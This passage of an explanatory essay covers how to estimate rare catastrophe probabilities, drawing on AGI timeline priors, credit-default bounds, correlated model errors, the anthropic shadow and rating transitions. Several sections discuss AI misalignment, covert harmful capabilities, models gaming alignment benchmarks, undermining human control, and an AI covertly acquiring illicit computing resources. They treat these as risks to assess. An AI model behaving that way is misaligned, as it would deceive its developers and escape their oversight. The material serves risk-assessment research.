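| First-trial probability | After 10 quiet years | After 70 quiet years |
|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 1/20 | 1/80 |
| 1/100 | 1/110 | 1/170 |
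| 1/1000 | 1/1010 | 1/1070 |

Ten years without a catastrophe halve an estimate that started at 1/10 but lower one that started at 1/1000 by only about 1%. The two columns count from 2016 and from 1956. With a starting estimate of 1/10, counting from 2016 gives a result four times as high as counting from 1956. The case for the later date is strong because no AI system of the 1960s could have caused a catastrophe, so those years provide no evidence about today's systems.

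Davidson found the same sensitivity for AGI. With f at 1/100, a start in 1956 gives an 8.9% chance of AGI by 2036, while a start in 5000 BC, on the theory that people have always tried to automate their work, gives 0.22%. The second calculation gives a Bronze Age year the same weight as a twentieth-century year. When Davidson weights each year by its technological progress, the seven millennia before 1956 count as about 140 trials and the probability rises to 5%.

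The number of virtual successes matters less within a sensible range. Suppose the estimate starts at 1/100 and 50 years pass without success. With a tenth of a virtual success, it drops to 1/600. Davidson considers that drop far too large for an unsurprising run of failures. With ten virtual successes, it falls only to 1/105. Davidson mostly uses one virtual success, which gives 1/150.

Davidson takes the first-trial probability from four reference classes. The most relevant, in Davidson's view, is ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field set out to build. Eleven examples took a median of 75 years, and after correcting for people's tendency to remember successes, Davidson gets about 1/300 a year. Past inventions that transformed work and society are so rare that they suggest less than 1/130 a year. Notable mathematical conjectures are solved at a rate of about 1/170 a year.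 This class has the best data, but Davidson considers it the least relevant. The last class rules out implausibly high values. If fields are now trying to build ten transformative technologies, a high first-trial probability for each would predict several of them within a decade, so Davidson caps it at 1/100.

Davidson settled on a starting probability between 1/1000 and 1/100, with a central value of 1/300, which gives a 4% chance of AGI by 2036. That chance rises to 8% if a trial is defined as a 1% increase in the total years researchers have spent on AI, and to 15% if it is defined as a 1% increase in the computing power behind the largest AI system, because both were growing fast and many trials would fit into the years before 2036. Davidson's overall estimate was 8%, with a low end of 1% and a high end of 18%. The framework deliberately ignores how capable AI systems already are. In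 2021 Davidson thought this made the near-term figures too high, but given how far AI has come since, it now more likely makes them too low.

Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), a guide to the framework, calls the choice of reference classes its most important part. A reader commenting on the forum version doubted that a "first trial" is clearly defined or has a sensible probability at all. Davidson's answer to this kind of worry is that the trials are only a convenient way to produce a probability distribution over how much time or effort AGI will take, and that one can judge this distribution directly without believing that history is a series of random trials.

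This answer works for a technology that people are trying to build. It is harder to apply to an AI catastrophe, because the best of Davidson's classes contains goals that scientists pursued, and hardly anybody is pursuing a catastrophe. The first-trial probability would have to come from classes like Freitas-Groff's, which give values from near zero to 67%. An estimator can still use the formula to calculate how much a record with no catastrophe should change that probability, and low starting values should change very little.

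### Must a sceptic accept any of these numbers?

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should give such estimates no weight. They identify three ways a forecaster could convince a sceptic and argue that all three fail for extinction from AI.

The inductive approach estimates a probability from the rate of past cases. Narayanan and Kapoor place events on a spectrum by how well this works. Coin tosses are at one end, followed by car accidents, where two reasonable datasets might give risks 20% apart, which is close enough for an insurer. Geopolitical events are further along, and extinction from AI is beyond all of them. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that animal extinctions and the industrial revolution provide no evidence about whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it, the source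 of most of the uncertainty.

The deductive way is to derive the probability from a theory. This works for asteroids because astronomers have seen thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to large ones. Physicists can also work out, partly from nuclear tests, how large an impact would darken the sky long enough to ruin agriculture. For AI, the nearest thing to a theory is a guess at how much computation the human brain performs. Even if the guess is right, we can't derive the probability of losing control of AI from it.

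The remaining option is subjective judgement, but subjective estimates differ by orders of magnitude, even among people who spent months trying to persuade each other in a forecasting tournament. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good track record can't show that a forecaster is skilled at estimating very small probabilities. Suppose two forecasters know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a forecast below 1%. That forecaster will overestimate a one-in-a-million risk ten-thousandfold. Yet if true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to tell the two apart with one common scoring rule, and around a trillion with another.

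Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusion also depends on the political premise that a government must justify restrictions, such as limits on the open release of AI models, with reasons that the people restricted can't reasonably reject. A probability estimate with no basis in past cases, theory or demonstrated forecasting skill doesn't meet that standard. Narayanan and Kapoor don't claim that unique events have no probabilities, and they don't object to forecasts of AI extinction as an academic exercise or an aid to private decisions.

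Defenders of the numbers reply that everyone who makes policy on AI already relies on some estimate, and that stating it as a number makes it possible to check. Suppose a sceptic puts the chance of AI extinction this century at one in a million. The sceptic also says that an AI-run cyberattack that shut down the American power grid for a day would raise this to one in a thousand, and that such an attack has a 1% chance of happening. These three numbers are inconsistent. By Bayes' rule, seeing an event that had a 1% chance can raise another probability at most a hundredfold, here to one in 10,000. The sceptic must therefore change at least one of the numbers, and would probably not have noticed the problem using words like "negligible" and "unlikely."

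Putting numbers on both events also helps to locate a disagreement. Someone who puts extinction at 10% and the cyberattack at 80% could raise their estimate of extinction to at most 12.5% after seeing the attack. The sceptic and the worrier therefore disagree about whether attacks like this are coming, which is a nearer question than extinction and easier to check.

Narayanan and Kapoor could accept all of this and keep their conclusion, because sharpening one's own thinking is different from justifying a restriction to someone who disagrees. Defenders who want to use the numbers in policy have to reject one of their premises. Freitas-Groff in effect rejects the one about reference classes, holding that a loose class still carries some information and that many loose classes together show a reasonable range. Others reject the standard of justification, because governments act on uncertain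 judgements in war and public health, and because doing nothing about AI also affects people who could reasonably object. Narayanan and Kapoor reject the idea that stating a belief precisely helps a policymaker, because they think the numbers begin as experts' vague fears and policymakers turn them back into vague fears.

The objection is strongest against a single figure offered to justify a costly law. It is weaker as a guide to what to do instead. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that suit a range of possible risks and would help even if the risk were negligible, but choosing such policies requires some idea of the range. They also say that restricting AI development is likely to increase the risk of extinction. A reader commenting on their essay pointed out that this is a confident claim about a quantity they say nobody can estimate.

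### Does the right number exist?

*Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities*, a 2026 essay, argues that even an ideal reasoner would have trouble choosing a starting probability for an AI catastrophe. It calls a probability canonical if reasonable scientific frameworks all arrive at roughly the same value from the available evidence. The chance of a huge asteroid strike is canonical because routine observations of orbits push everyone towards the same narrow estimate. The essay argues that the probability of an AI catastrophe is not canonical.

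The argument starts from a common way of setting priors, which gives more weight to simpler hypotheses and measures simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that expresses the hypothesis. That length depends on the programming language, and the essay treats a worldview as a kind of language. It illustrates this with two well-known writers on AI risk. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has compared building superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die, and Eliezer Yudkowsky answered with a parable about people who welcome an incoming asteroid. In a language suited to Yudkowsky's view, an AI that pursues the wrong goals and kills everyone is quick to describe, so it becomes the default. The same story takes much longer to describe in a language suited to Bostrom's view, where the simple hypothesis is a future in which institutions keep the risk in check.

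Averaging over many models doesn't remove the problem, because changing the language shortens or lengthens the descriptions of all the high-risk models at once. The length of the rules for translating between the two languages limits the disagreement, but for worldviews that are far apart, this limit may be too loose to help.

Freitas-Groff's class of threatening inventions contains past inventions for which one could have told a story about the end of humanity. There are about 80 if each invention is counted separately and nine if they are grouped by kind, and none has caused extinction. With a Jeffreys prior, the estimated probability that the next case causes extinction is 0.6% on the first count and 5% on the second. The finer count lowers the estimate about eightfold because superhuman AI is a single new case on either count. Dividing past years into months doesn't have this effect,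 because a future year also divides into months.

We can't tell from the record which count is correct, and a longer record of the same kind wouldn't help. After twice as many harmless inventions and twice as many harmless kinds, the estimates would be 0.3% and 2.6%, still about eightfold apart. So the essay is right that the choice of framework can determine the answer. But an eightfold difference doesn't mean "any number will do," and we can still argue for one count over the other. If superhuman AI is a new kind of threat rather than another invention of an old kind, the second count fits better.

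The essay also claims that evidence can never settle such disputes. A year without a catastrophe fits the optimist's and the pessimist's theories equally well, so it doesn't change their relative odds. Some evidence even widens the disagreement. If a new model discovers many unknown security holes, the pessimist sees capabilities outpacing control, while the optimist sees a warning that will prompt regulators to act. The essay concludes that even a thousand years of safe AI would not eliminate the influence of the priors.

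Whether evidence eventually outweighs the starting probability depends on the pessimist's theory. The two people who started at 1/10 and 1/1000 a year under Davidson's formula are still fiftyfold apart after ten years without a catastrophe. After a thousand such years, their estimates are 1/1010 and 1/2000, about a factor of two apart. Evidence therefore washes out priors for anyone who expects a roughly constant risk each year, but not for someone who expects no catastrophe until AI passes some level of capability, because that theory predicts the years without a catastrophe as strongly as the optimist's does. People who fear superhuman AI usually hold this second kind of theory.

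People often define an existential catastrophe as the permanent loss of humanity's potential, but no finite stretch of history can confirm that a loss is permanent, since humanity might recover later. Computing a probability therefore requires a cruder test that misclassifies some futures, and people with different worldviews will pick different tests. *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves) surveys the candidate definitions, which differ, for example, on whether the loss is one of potential or of expected value. An event with a fixed threshold and date, such as AI systems killing at least a million people before 2050, avoids this problem. Defining the event this way removes one source of disagreement, but people can still disagree about the prior.

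The essay proposes that the two sides agree in advance on a precursor, a lesser event on the path to the catastrophe, and on which way it should move their estimates. Its example is an AI system that acquires $100 million of illicit computing resources on its own. Agreeing only that this would come before a catastrophe is not enough, because seeing it would move their estimates further apart if one side took it as a sign of doom and the other as a useful warning. If both agree beforehand that it raises the risk, and their theories predict it at different rates, then each year with or without it is evidence that can bring their estimates closer.

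## Shared causes and changing conditions

A record of no defaults among 300 borrowers provides 300 separate pieces of evidence only if the borrowers' outcomes are independent. A recession pushes many companies into default at once, and in a good year weak companies survive alongside strong ones. A factor that makes many units fail together, such as a recession, is a shared cause. Shared causes make a clean record weaker evidence of low risk, because the whole group may have had good conditions.

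### The one-factor model

Pluto and Tasche put a shared cause into their bounds with a model that the Basel Committee also built its capital formula on. Over a year, the value of each borrower's assets changes by

V = √ρ × S + √(1 − ρ) × ξ.

S is the state of the economy, which is the same for every borrower, and ξ is the borrower's own luck. They are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The asset correlation ρ sets how much of the change comes from the economy. A borrower defaults if V falls below a threshold, which the model sets so that the average chance of default over all possible years is p.

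Once S is known, the borrowers are independent again, with a default probability of

p(S) = Φ((Φ⁻¹(p) − √ρ × S) / √(1 − ρ)),

where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal draw falls below x, and Φ⁻¹ reverses it. Take p = 1.89% and ρ = 12%, the lowest correlation in the Basel II formula for loans to companies. In a middling year (S = 0) the default probability is 1.3%. In a very good year (S = 2) it is 0.16%, and in a very bad one (S = −2) it is 7%, which means about 21 defaults among 300 borrowers.

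To find the chance that none of the 300 borrowers defaults, the estimator averages (1 − p(S))^300 over all possible values of S. With a default probability of 1.89%, that chance is 10%, and about two thirds of it comes from the best sixth of years. If the borrowers were independent with the same default probability, the chance would be only one in 300. Allowing for shared conditions raises the 90% bound for grade C, the weakest grade in Pluto and Tasche's example, from 0.76% to 1.89%, because a good year could explain why none of the borrowers defaulted.

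An effective sample size expresses the loss as a number of trials. For grade C, 121 independent borrowers without a default would give the same 1.89% bound. The other grades, whose bounds also draw on the records of riskier borrowers, lose even more:

| Grade | Borrowers that count towards the bound | 90% bound if independent | 90% bound with 12% correlation | Independent borrowers that would give the same bound | 90% bound with correlation, after five clean years |
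|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 800 | 0.29% | 0.86% | 267 | 0.11% |
| B | 700 | 0.33% | 0.96% | 239 | 0.13% |
| C | 300 | 0.76% | 1.89% | 121 | 0.26% |

The effective sample size also depends on the confidence level. Grade C's 300 borrowers are equivalent to about 187 independent ones at 50% confidence, but only about 67 at 99.9%. Ruling out a high default probability with great confidence requires ruling out that the year was exceptionally good, and more borrowers from the same year help little with that. Pluto and Tasche consider keeping the simple formula and choosing a higher confidence level to make up for the correlation, but they point out that nobody has shown how much higher it should be. In this example, it would have to be 99.7% instead of 90%.

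A 12% correlation between asset values causes a correlation of under 2% between defaults when p is 1.89%. The smaller correlation would be hard to notice in a list of defaults, but it is enough to remove more than half of the evidence.

At a correlation of 100%, either all the borrowers default or none do. The chance of a year without defaults is then 1 − p whether there are 300 borrowers or 300 million, so the whole portfolio counts as one trial. After one such year, the 90% upper confidence bound on p is 90%.

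### What more years add

After five years without a default, the 90% bound for grade C falls from 1.89% to 0.26%. It would be 0.15% if the 1,500 borrower-years were independent, but they are equivalent to only about 880 independent trials, up from 121 after one year. Extra years help much more than extra borrowers would, because each year brings a new draw of S. If p were 1.89%, a year without defaults would have a 10% chance, and five in a row would have about a 1 in 100,000 chance if the years were independent.

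This works even if the years are not completely unrelated. Pluto and Tasche assume that S has a correlation of 0.3 between one year and the next, 0.09 between years two apart, and under 0.01 between the first year and the fifth. They considered defaults five years apart nearly independent, though they call their parameter values purely illustrative. If the same S instead lasted through all five years, the bound would be about 0.52%, twice as high. Good conditions can last a long time, as the eighteen years without a default among S&P's AA-rated companies suggest.

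Banks can check the correlation against years when borrowers defaulted. Tasche mentions a later method for estimating the correlations within a year and between years, and says it works reasonably if the series is not too short and includes some defaults. A record with no failures cannot be used this way, because it fits both independent trials with a low failure rate and strongly correlated trials with a much higher one. Anyone estimating the probability of an AI catastrophe therefore has to assume a correlation or argue for one from what is known about the systems.

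### Copies of one model, and different models

Copies of a language model share the same weights, the numbers set in training that determine how the model responds. Their sessions still differ, because users ask different things and the software picks each word partly at random. These differences correspond to ξ, and S corresponds to anything that affects every copy, such as a newly published trick for getting round the model's safety training or a faulty update to a tool they all use.

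Suppose a developer runs a million sessions a day for 100 days without a serious failure. For accidents that occur independently in each session, this is 100 million trials, and the 95% upper bound is about 3 in 100 million per session. Now consider a condition that could arise on any given day and make copies of the model fail everywhere. For that cause there have been only 100 trials, so the 95% upper bound is 2.95% a day, and running ten million sessions a day would not lower it. If the condition requires something that has not happened yet, such as the copies controlling a system that nobody has connected them to, even the 100 days do not count as trials.

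The 100 days are also less independent than Pluto and Tasche's years, which are nearly separate draws. The model's weights stay the same throughout, so a flaw in them persists from day to day. A single model's record is therefore closer to the case where S keeps the same value for all five years.

Models from different companies are not fully separate trials, because developers train them on much of the same text from the web, with similar architectures and methods, and some train on the outputs of other companies' models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compares the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen at random among three wrong answers. Models from the same company or with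 the same architecture shared more of their errors, but the larger and more accurate models made highly correlated errors even when both company and architecture differed.

Goel and colleagues found a similar trend in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025). Models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable. A model acting as a judge also gave higher scores to models that resembled it. This is a problem for developers who use one model to check another, because the checker is most likely to miss mistakes it would have made itself.

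Part of the agreement may come from the tests. If the answer key is wrong, every model that knows the right answer is marked wrong in the same way, which would affect the best models most. Some questions also have one tempting wrong option that people would choose too. So the 60% is evidence of shared causes, but using it as ρ in the one-factor model would be a mistake, and shared errors on exam questions are very different from shared catastrophic failures.

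A standard formula shows how much a substantial correlation would matter. If n measurements each have a correlation of r with every other, their average is as precise as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent ones. Ten models whose failures had a correlation of 0.5 would count as 1.8 models, and no number of them would ever count as more than two. (The formula measures the precision of an average, so it doesn't reproduce the 121 above, which is about ruling out high rates with a clean record.) An estimator who counts the good behaviour of a dozen companies' models as a dozen clean trials is probably counting too many.

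### Clean records from weaker systems

In the one-factor model, conditions vary from year to year but p stays fixed, so a long enough record would reveal it. The model leaves out the fact that each generation of AI systems can do things the last could not. If an AI catastrophe requires abilities that no system has had so far, the clean record comes only from systems that lacked them and provides very little evidence about the next ones.

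This distinction affects how to read careful outside assessments. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers the risks from the Claude models the company had in July, including misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. The report claims, among other things, that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, broadly the ability to do harm without anyone noticing. It also claims that experience with earlier Anthropic models makes severe hidden misalignment unlikely in the new ones.

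Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed these arguments in October for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. The review was fairly light, as the reviewers worked only from the internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication, though it removed nothing.

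METR (2025) thought that Claude Opus 4 could in theory be reasoning in misaligned ways that Anthropic's tests would not make obvious, but considered this unlikely given experience with previous models and Opus 4's limited capabilities. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers the later Opus 4.6, cites weeks of public use without major incidents among its evidence for low risk.

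Weeks of public use are a good test for misbehaviour that is common and within the model's present abilities, but a much weaker test for misbehaviour that the model would attempt only if it could succeed. An argument from limited capabilities does reasonably cover that second kind, but it holds only until models gain the capabilities, which may happen soon. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that automates research. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, add that these capabilities are getting harder to measure, so it is becoming less clear when the argument will stop holding.

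Anthropic lists as a limitation that relevant capabilities and propensities might change suddenly with scale. Experience with earlier models gives little protection against that, because it is informative only if new models resemble old ones. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, goes further and argues that it is hard to bound the risk confidently even over a few months. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a system might try to undermine human control, and it is hard to tell whether a model that does well on a company's alignment benchmarks has only learned to do well on benchmarks.

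### What quiet years are worth

We can use Bayes' rule to calculate how much a clean record counts against a danger of this sort. The rule multiplies the odds of one hypothesis over another by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence under the first hypothesis divided by its probability under the second.

Suppose Clara considers two theories equally likely. The first is that AI systems have carried a 20% chance of catastrophe every year for the last ten years, and the second is that they have carried no risk. Ten years without a catastrophe have a probability of 0.8^10, or 10.7%, under the first theory and 100% under the second. Clara's probability for the first theory therefore falls from 50% to 9.7%.

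David also gives equal odds to danger and safety, but under his dangerous theory the 20% annual risk begins only once systems pass some level of capability, and none has passed it yet. Ten quiet years therefore have a probability of 100% under both theories, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and David's probability of danger stays at 50%.

David is probably too sure about where the threshold lies. Suppose he thinks that, if the dangerous theory is true, there is a 30% chance that systems passed the threshold two years ago. The quiet record then has a probability of 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.8², or 89%, under that theory, and his probability for the theory drops only from 50% to 47%. The record has a larger effect on when he expects the danger to begin. If the theory is true, the chance that systems have already passed the threshold falls from 30% to about 22%, so he should expect it to be further off.

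Years without a catastrophe become evidence about the danger only once the danger is present. If David knew that systems had just passed the threshold, one more year without a catastrophe would lower his probability for the dangerous theory from 50% to 44%, and three would lower it to 34%. Waiting for that evidence is risky, because if the dangerous theory is true, there is nearly an even chance of a catastrophe within those three years.

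A sceptic can fairly object that no track record could disprove a theory that always puts the threshold just beyond the latest system. David can answer this by naming in advance the capabilities that mark the threshold, much as optimists and pessimists could agree on a precursor. Kinniment and colleagues' finding makes this harder, because people who agree on a threshold must also agree on when a system has passed it.

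### Catastrophes that leave no witnesses

Another reason to doubt a clean record applies only to catastrophes that might kill everyone. Nobody can look back on an event that wiped out all possible observers, so the records people have come only from worlds that survived. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom argue in *Anthropic shadow* (2010) that these records make deadly events look rarer than they are. ("Anthropic" here refers to reasoning from the existence of observers, not the company.)

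If half of 1,000 Earth-like planets have a volcanic eruption of a type that kills everyone nine times out of ten, 500 planets never have one and people survive one on 50 others. Of the 550 planets that still have inhabitants, 91% have no eruption in their past. If only a tenth of the planets have an eruption, 900 never have one and people survive one on 10 others, so 99% of the inhabited planets have no eruption in their past. Inhabitants who find no past eruption therefore learn little about which case they are in. If they began by thinking the two cases equally likely, the probability that eruptions are common falls only to 48%. If the eruption always kills everyone, no inhabited planet has one in its past, and the inhabitants seem to learn nothing from its absence.

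Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, rejects the claim that this biases estimates from the historical record. The argument above takes the inhabitants' existence as given, but their existence is also evidence. When eruptions are common, 550 planets in 1,000 still have inhabitants, and when they are rare, 910 do, so being alive favours the theory that eruptions are rare. The probability of being alive with no eruption on record is 500 in 1,000 if eruptions are common and 900 in 1,000 if they are rare. These are the same as the chances of no eruption, so the two selection effects cancel. The probability that eruptions are common falls to 36%, as it would for someone who had never heard of the anthropic shadow.

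The shadow argument is persuasive because it resembles survivorship bias, but the resemblance is imperfect. An officer who questions pilots returning from a raid learns nothing from the fact that they all survived, because he can only question survivors. Humanity is instead in the position of a pilot who has returned from twenty raids. He does learn something about how deadly raids are, because he could have died.

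The anthropic shadow returns under some ways of reasoning. If there are a great many planets, and people treat themselves as random draws from those alive today, they learn nothing from their own existence, and only the 91% and the 99% matter. This result depends on a special choice about whom to count as a possible observer, and Thomas's side of the argument looks stronger without it.

The dispute can matter a good deal for natural risks. Turchin (2022), in *A Pin and a Balloon*, accepts the anthropic shadow and infers that a sterilising catastrophe may be long overdue, so that unexpectedly small human actions could trigger one. If Thomas is right, Earth's long survival is evidence that it is not so fragile.

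The anthropic shadow matters less for AI, because most of the events people call AI catastrophes would leave survivors who knew about them. For extinction, Thomas's reasoning implies that the ordinary calculation still applies. Suppose one theory says that AI had a 10% chance of killing everyone in each of the last ten years, and a rival theory says the chance was 0.1% each year. If the two theories start out equally likely, the fact that people are still here lowers the probability of the first to 26%. An observer on another planet would reach the same figure.

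## Estimating a rare outcome from the steps that lead to it

Even when a rare event has not happened, the smaller steps that lead to it are evidence about how likely it is. Transition studies of credit ratings, for example, use downgrades as well as the record of defaults. Companies lose the top rating fairly often, companies with middling ratings are downgraded further, and companies with the worst ratings default in large numbers.

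### How transition studies count

Rating agencies publish yearly studies of how companies move between grades. The analyst lists every company that has a rating on 1 January and looks up the same companies on 31 December. If N_i companies started in grade i and N_ij of them ended in grade j, the estimated probability of that move is

p_ij = N_ij / N_i.

This is the cohort method. A transition matrix is a table of these probabilities, with a row for each starting grade and a column for each possible ending.

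S&P Global Ratings' *Default, Transition, and Recovery* (2025) reports how companies' ratings changed over one year, averaged across 1981 to 2024. Of the companies that started a year with an AAA rating, 87.28% still had it at the end, 8.92% had moved to AA, 0.51% had moved to A, and 3.08% no longer had a rating. The default rate was 0.00% for AAA companies, 0.02% for AA companies, and 26.12% for companies in the lowest group, CCC/C. Defaults worldwide fell by 19% in 2025, according to S&P Global's *Defaults Down, Credit Quality Up*. Sheridan (2026) notes that none of the companies that defaulted that year had an investment-grade rating at the time, though one had held such a rating a year earlier.

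The zero default rate for AAA companies is based on few companies, at least recently. Only seven had the rating on 1 January 2024, and a year without defaults among seven companies rules out, at 95% confidence, only default probabilities above 35%. Companies that start at AAA can also default much later. Eight companies whose first rating was AAA have defaulted since 1981, including General Motors and Eastman Kodak, on average 18 years after that first rating. Most companies that default decline gradually. The median rating is B+ seven years before default, B− nine months before, and CCC one month before.

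The cohort method uses little of this history. If no company moved from one grade to another during the year, it gives that move a probability of zero. It also ignores everything that happens between the two dates. A company that falls from A to B in March and defaults in October counts as a default from A, and its seven months in B do not affect the estimate for B.

### Twenty companies, worked through

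Lando and Skødeberg (2002), in *Analyzing rating transitions and rating drift with continuous observations*, use the exact date of every rating change instead. Their invented example has two grades, A and B, plus default. Ten companies start the year in A and ten in B. One company falls from A to B after one month, and another rises from B to A after two months. Both stay in their new grades. A third company, which started in B, defaults after six months.

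The cohort method gives a company in A a 10% chance of falling to B and no chance of defaulting. It gives a company in B a 10% chance of rising to A and a 10% chance of defaulting.

Lando and Skødeberg divide the number of moves by the time companies spent exposed to them, measured in firm-years. Nine companies were in A all year, one was there for a month before it fell, and one arrived in time to spend ten months there. That makes 9 + 1/12 + 10/12 = 9.92 firm-years, in which one company fell to B, so the rate is 1/9.92, or 0.1008 a year. For B, eight companies stayed all year, and the other three spent two, six and eleven months there, which makes 9.58 firm-years. One rise and one default in that time give a rate of 0.1043 a year for each. These rates form the generator matrix, Λ:

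| From | To A | To B | To default |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.1008 | 0.1008 | 0 |
| B | 0.1043 | −0.2087 | 0.1043 |
| Default | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each diagonal entry is minus the total rate of leaving that grade, so every row adds up to zero. The bottom row is all zeros because the method treats default as final.

The table has rates per year, and to turn them into probabilities over a period of t years, the analyst takes the matrix exponential:

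P(t) = exp(Λt) = I + Λt + (Λt)²/2 + (Λt)³/6 + …

I is the matrix for no movement, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The term Λ adds nothing to the chance that a company in A defaults within a year, because no company went straight from A to default. The next term adds 0.1008 × 0.1043 / 2, or 0.526%. This is the rate of falling to B times the rate of defaulting from B, halved because a company that falls at a random moment has on average half the year left to default. The third term subtracts 0.054%, since a company that has already left a grade can't leave it again. The remaining terms are tiny, and the total is 0.475%.

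Lando and Skødeberg report 0.495%. They use a rate of 0.1091 for B, which corresponds to 9.17 firm-years and doesn't quite match the histories they describe. With either rate, the generator gives about half a percent, while the cohort method gives zero. The generator's estimate is above zero even though no company that started in A defaulted, because it combines one company's fall from A with a different company's default from B.

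With so little data, the result also depends on how the analyst treats timing. Lando and Skødeberg show the Aalen-Johansen estimator, which keeps the moves in the order they happened. After one month, one in ten of the companies in A falls to B. After two months, one in eleven of those in B leaves for A. After six months, one in ten of those still in B defaults. The estimated probability of falling to B, staying there and then defaulting is 1/10 × 10/11 × 1/10, or 0.909%. This is nearly twice the generator's estimate because the fall happened early in the year and the default later, while the generator spreads both risks evenly over the twelve months. On large samples the difference nearly disappears. For BBB companies in 1997, the two estimates are 0.125% and 0.128%.

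### The same method on real ratings

Lando and Skødeberg then applied the cohort and generator methods to S&P's ratings for 1988 to 1998. These are the one-year default probabilities:

| Grade | Cohort | Generator |
|---|---|---|
| AAA | 0.00% | 0.01% |
| AA | 0.00% | 0.01% |
| A | 0.03% | 0.02% |
| BBB | 0.18% | 0.08% |
| BB | 0.95% | 0.65% |
| B | 5.00% | 4.40% |
| CCC | 20.48% | 37.60% |

The 0.01% for AAA comes entirely from indirect paths, as in the small example. The figure for CCC jumps because many companies enter CCC during the year and default soon afterwards. The cohort method counts those defaults against the grades the companies held on 1 January, while the generator counts both the defaults and the short stays under CCC. Its rates imply that companies leave CCC after about a year on average, and that about 60% of those that leave do so by defaulting. Lando and Skødeberg warn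 that the figure may still be too high for ordinary CCC companies, because their CCC category includes companies rated CC and C, nearly all of which ended in default or had their ratings withdrawn.

For grades A to B, the generator gives lower default probabilities than the cohort method, which is a warning sign. The cohort figure for BBB is the average yearly share of BBB companies that defaulted within the year, and the generator's estimate is less than half of that. If the chain's assumptions were right, the two methods should roughly agree wherever there are plenty of defaults to count.

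### Where a company came from

The main assumption is that a company's next move depends only on its present grade, not on how it reached that grade or how long it has been there. A process like this is called a Markov chain. The assumption allowed Lando and Skødeberg to combine one company's fall from A with another company's default from B.

Lando and Skødeberg tested whether a company's past rating changes affect its next one, using 6,659 companies that S&P had rated between 1981 and 1997. Earlier studies had found that, after a downgrade, another downgrade was more common than an upgrade. This is weak evidence that history matters, because a company near the top of the scale has more room to fall than to rise, whatever its history. Lando and Skødeberg instead compared companies in the same grade, separating those that had fallen into it from those that had risen into it. In 14 of 17 grades,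 the companies that had fallen were significantly more likely to fall again, and from BBB they did so at more than three times the rate of the others. Analysts call this rating momentum. Momentum after upgrades was weaker and appeared in only a few grades.

The rate of downgrades also depended on how long a company had held its grade. For a company rated A, each further year in the grade cut that rate by about 40%. Lando and Skødeberg suggest that agencies may be reluctant to move a rating by more than one notch at a time. A company in serious trouble would then pass quickly through several grades, so companies that had just entered a grade would often be on their way down.

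S&P's tables allow a rough check of how much this matters. If the Markov assumption held and the rates stayed constant, raising the average one-year matrix to the fifth power would reproduce the five-year default rates. For AAA this gives 0.11%, but S&P observed 0.34%. For BBB it gives 1.0% against an observed 1.4%, and for BB 4.1% against 6.0%. The calculated rates are too low for every grade except the lowest. Some of the shortfall comes from companies that default after they stop being rated, which this calculation leaves out, but they are only about 15% of all defaults. The AAA figure also depends on very few companies. Still, most of the errors are in the direction that momentum would produce.

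### Hidden "excited" states

*Confidence Sets for Continuous-time Rating Transition Probabilities* (Christensen, Hansen and Lando, 2004) keeps the Markov chain but adds more states. It uses Moody's ratings, which run Aaa, Aa, A, Baa, Ba, B, Caa and correspond to S&P's AAA to CCC. A company downgraded to Baa enters an "excited" version of that grade, written Baa*. From there it can move to ordinary Baa, be upgraded, default, or be downgraded again to Ba*. The next move still depends only on the current state, but the state now includes some of the company's history.

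Nobody can observe a company leaving the excited state, because its published rating is Baa before and after. Christensen and colleagues therefore start by guessing all the rates, use those rates and the observed rating histories to calculate the expected number of hidden moves of each kind, re-estimate the rates from these expected numbers, and repeat until the rates stop changing. They add excited states only to Baa, Ba, B and Caa, because there are too few downgrades into the grades above.

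The excited companies were indeed riskier. Between 1987 and 1991, a period that included a recession and the American savings and loan crisis, the one-year default probability was 48% in Caa* against 11% in ordinary Caa, and 9.1% in B* against 3.3% in B. (In the calm years from 1995 to 1999, Ba* came out slightly safer than Ba.) The new states also raised the estimates for the top grades, although these have no excited states of their own:

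| Grade | 1987–91, plain chain | 1987–91, with excited states | 1995–99, plain chain | 1995–99, with excited states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aaa | 1 in 2.8 million | 1 in 1.4 million | 1 in 92 billion | 1 in 12 billion |
| Aa | 1 in 63,000 | 1 in 34,000 | 1 in 350 million | 1 in 47 million |
| A | 1 in 17,000 | 1 in 9,400 | 1 in 3 million | 1 in 420,000 |

Nearly all defaults from high credit grades happen through a series of downgrades. When each downgrade makes the next more likely, falls through many grades happen more often than in a simple chain where earlier downgrades have no effect, roughly twice as often in bad years and seven or eight times as often in good years.

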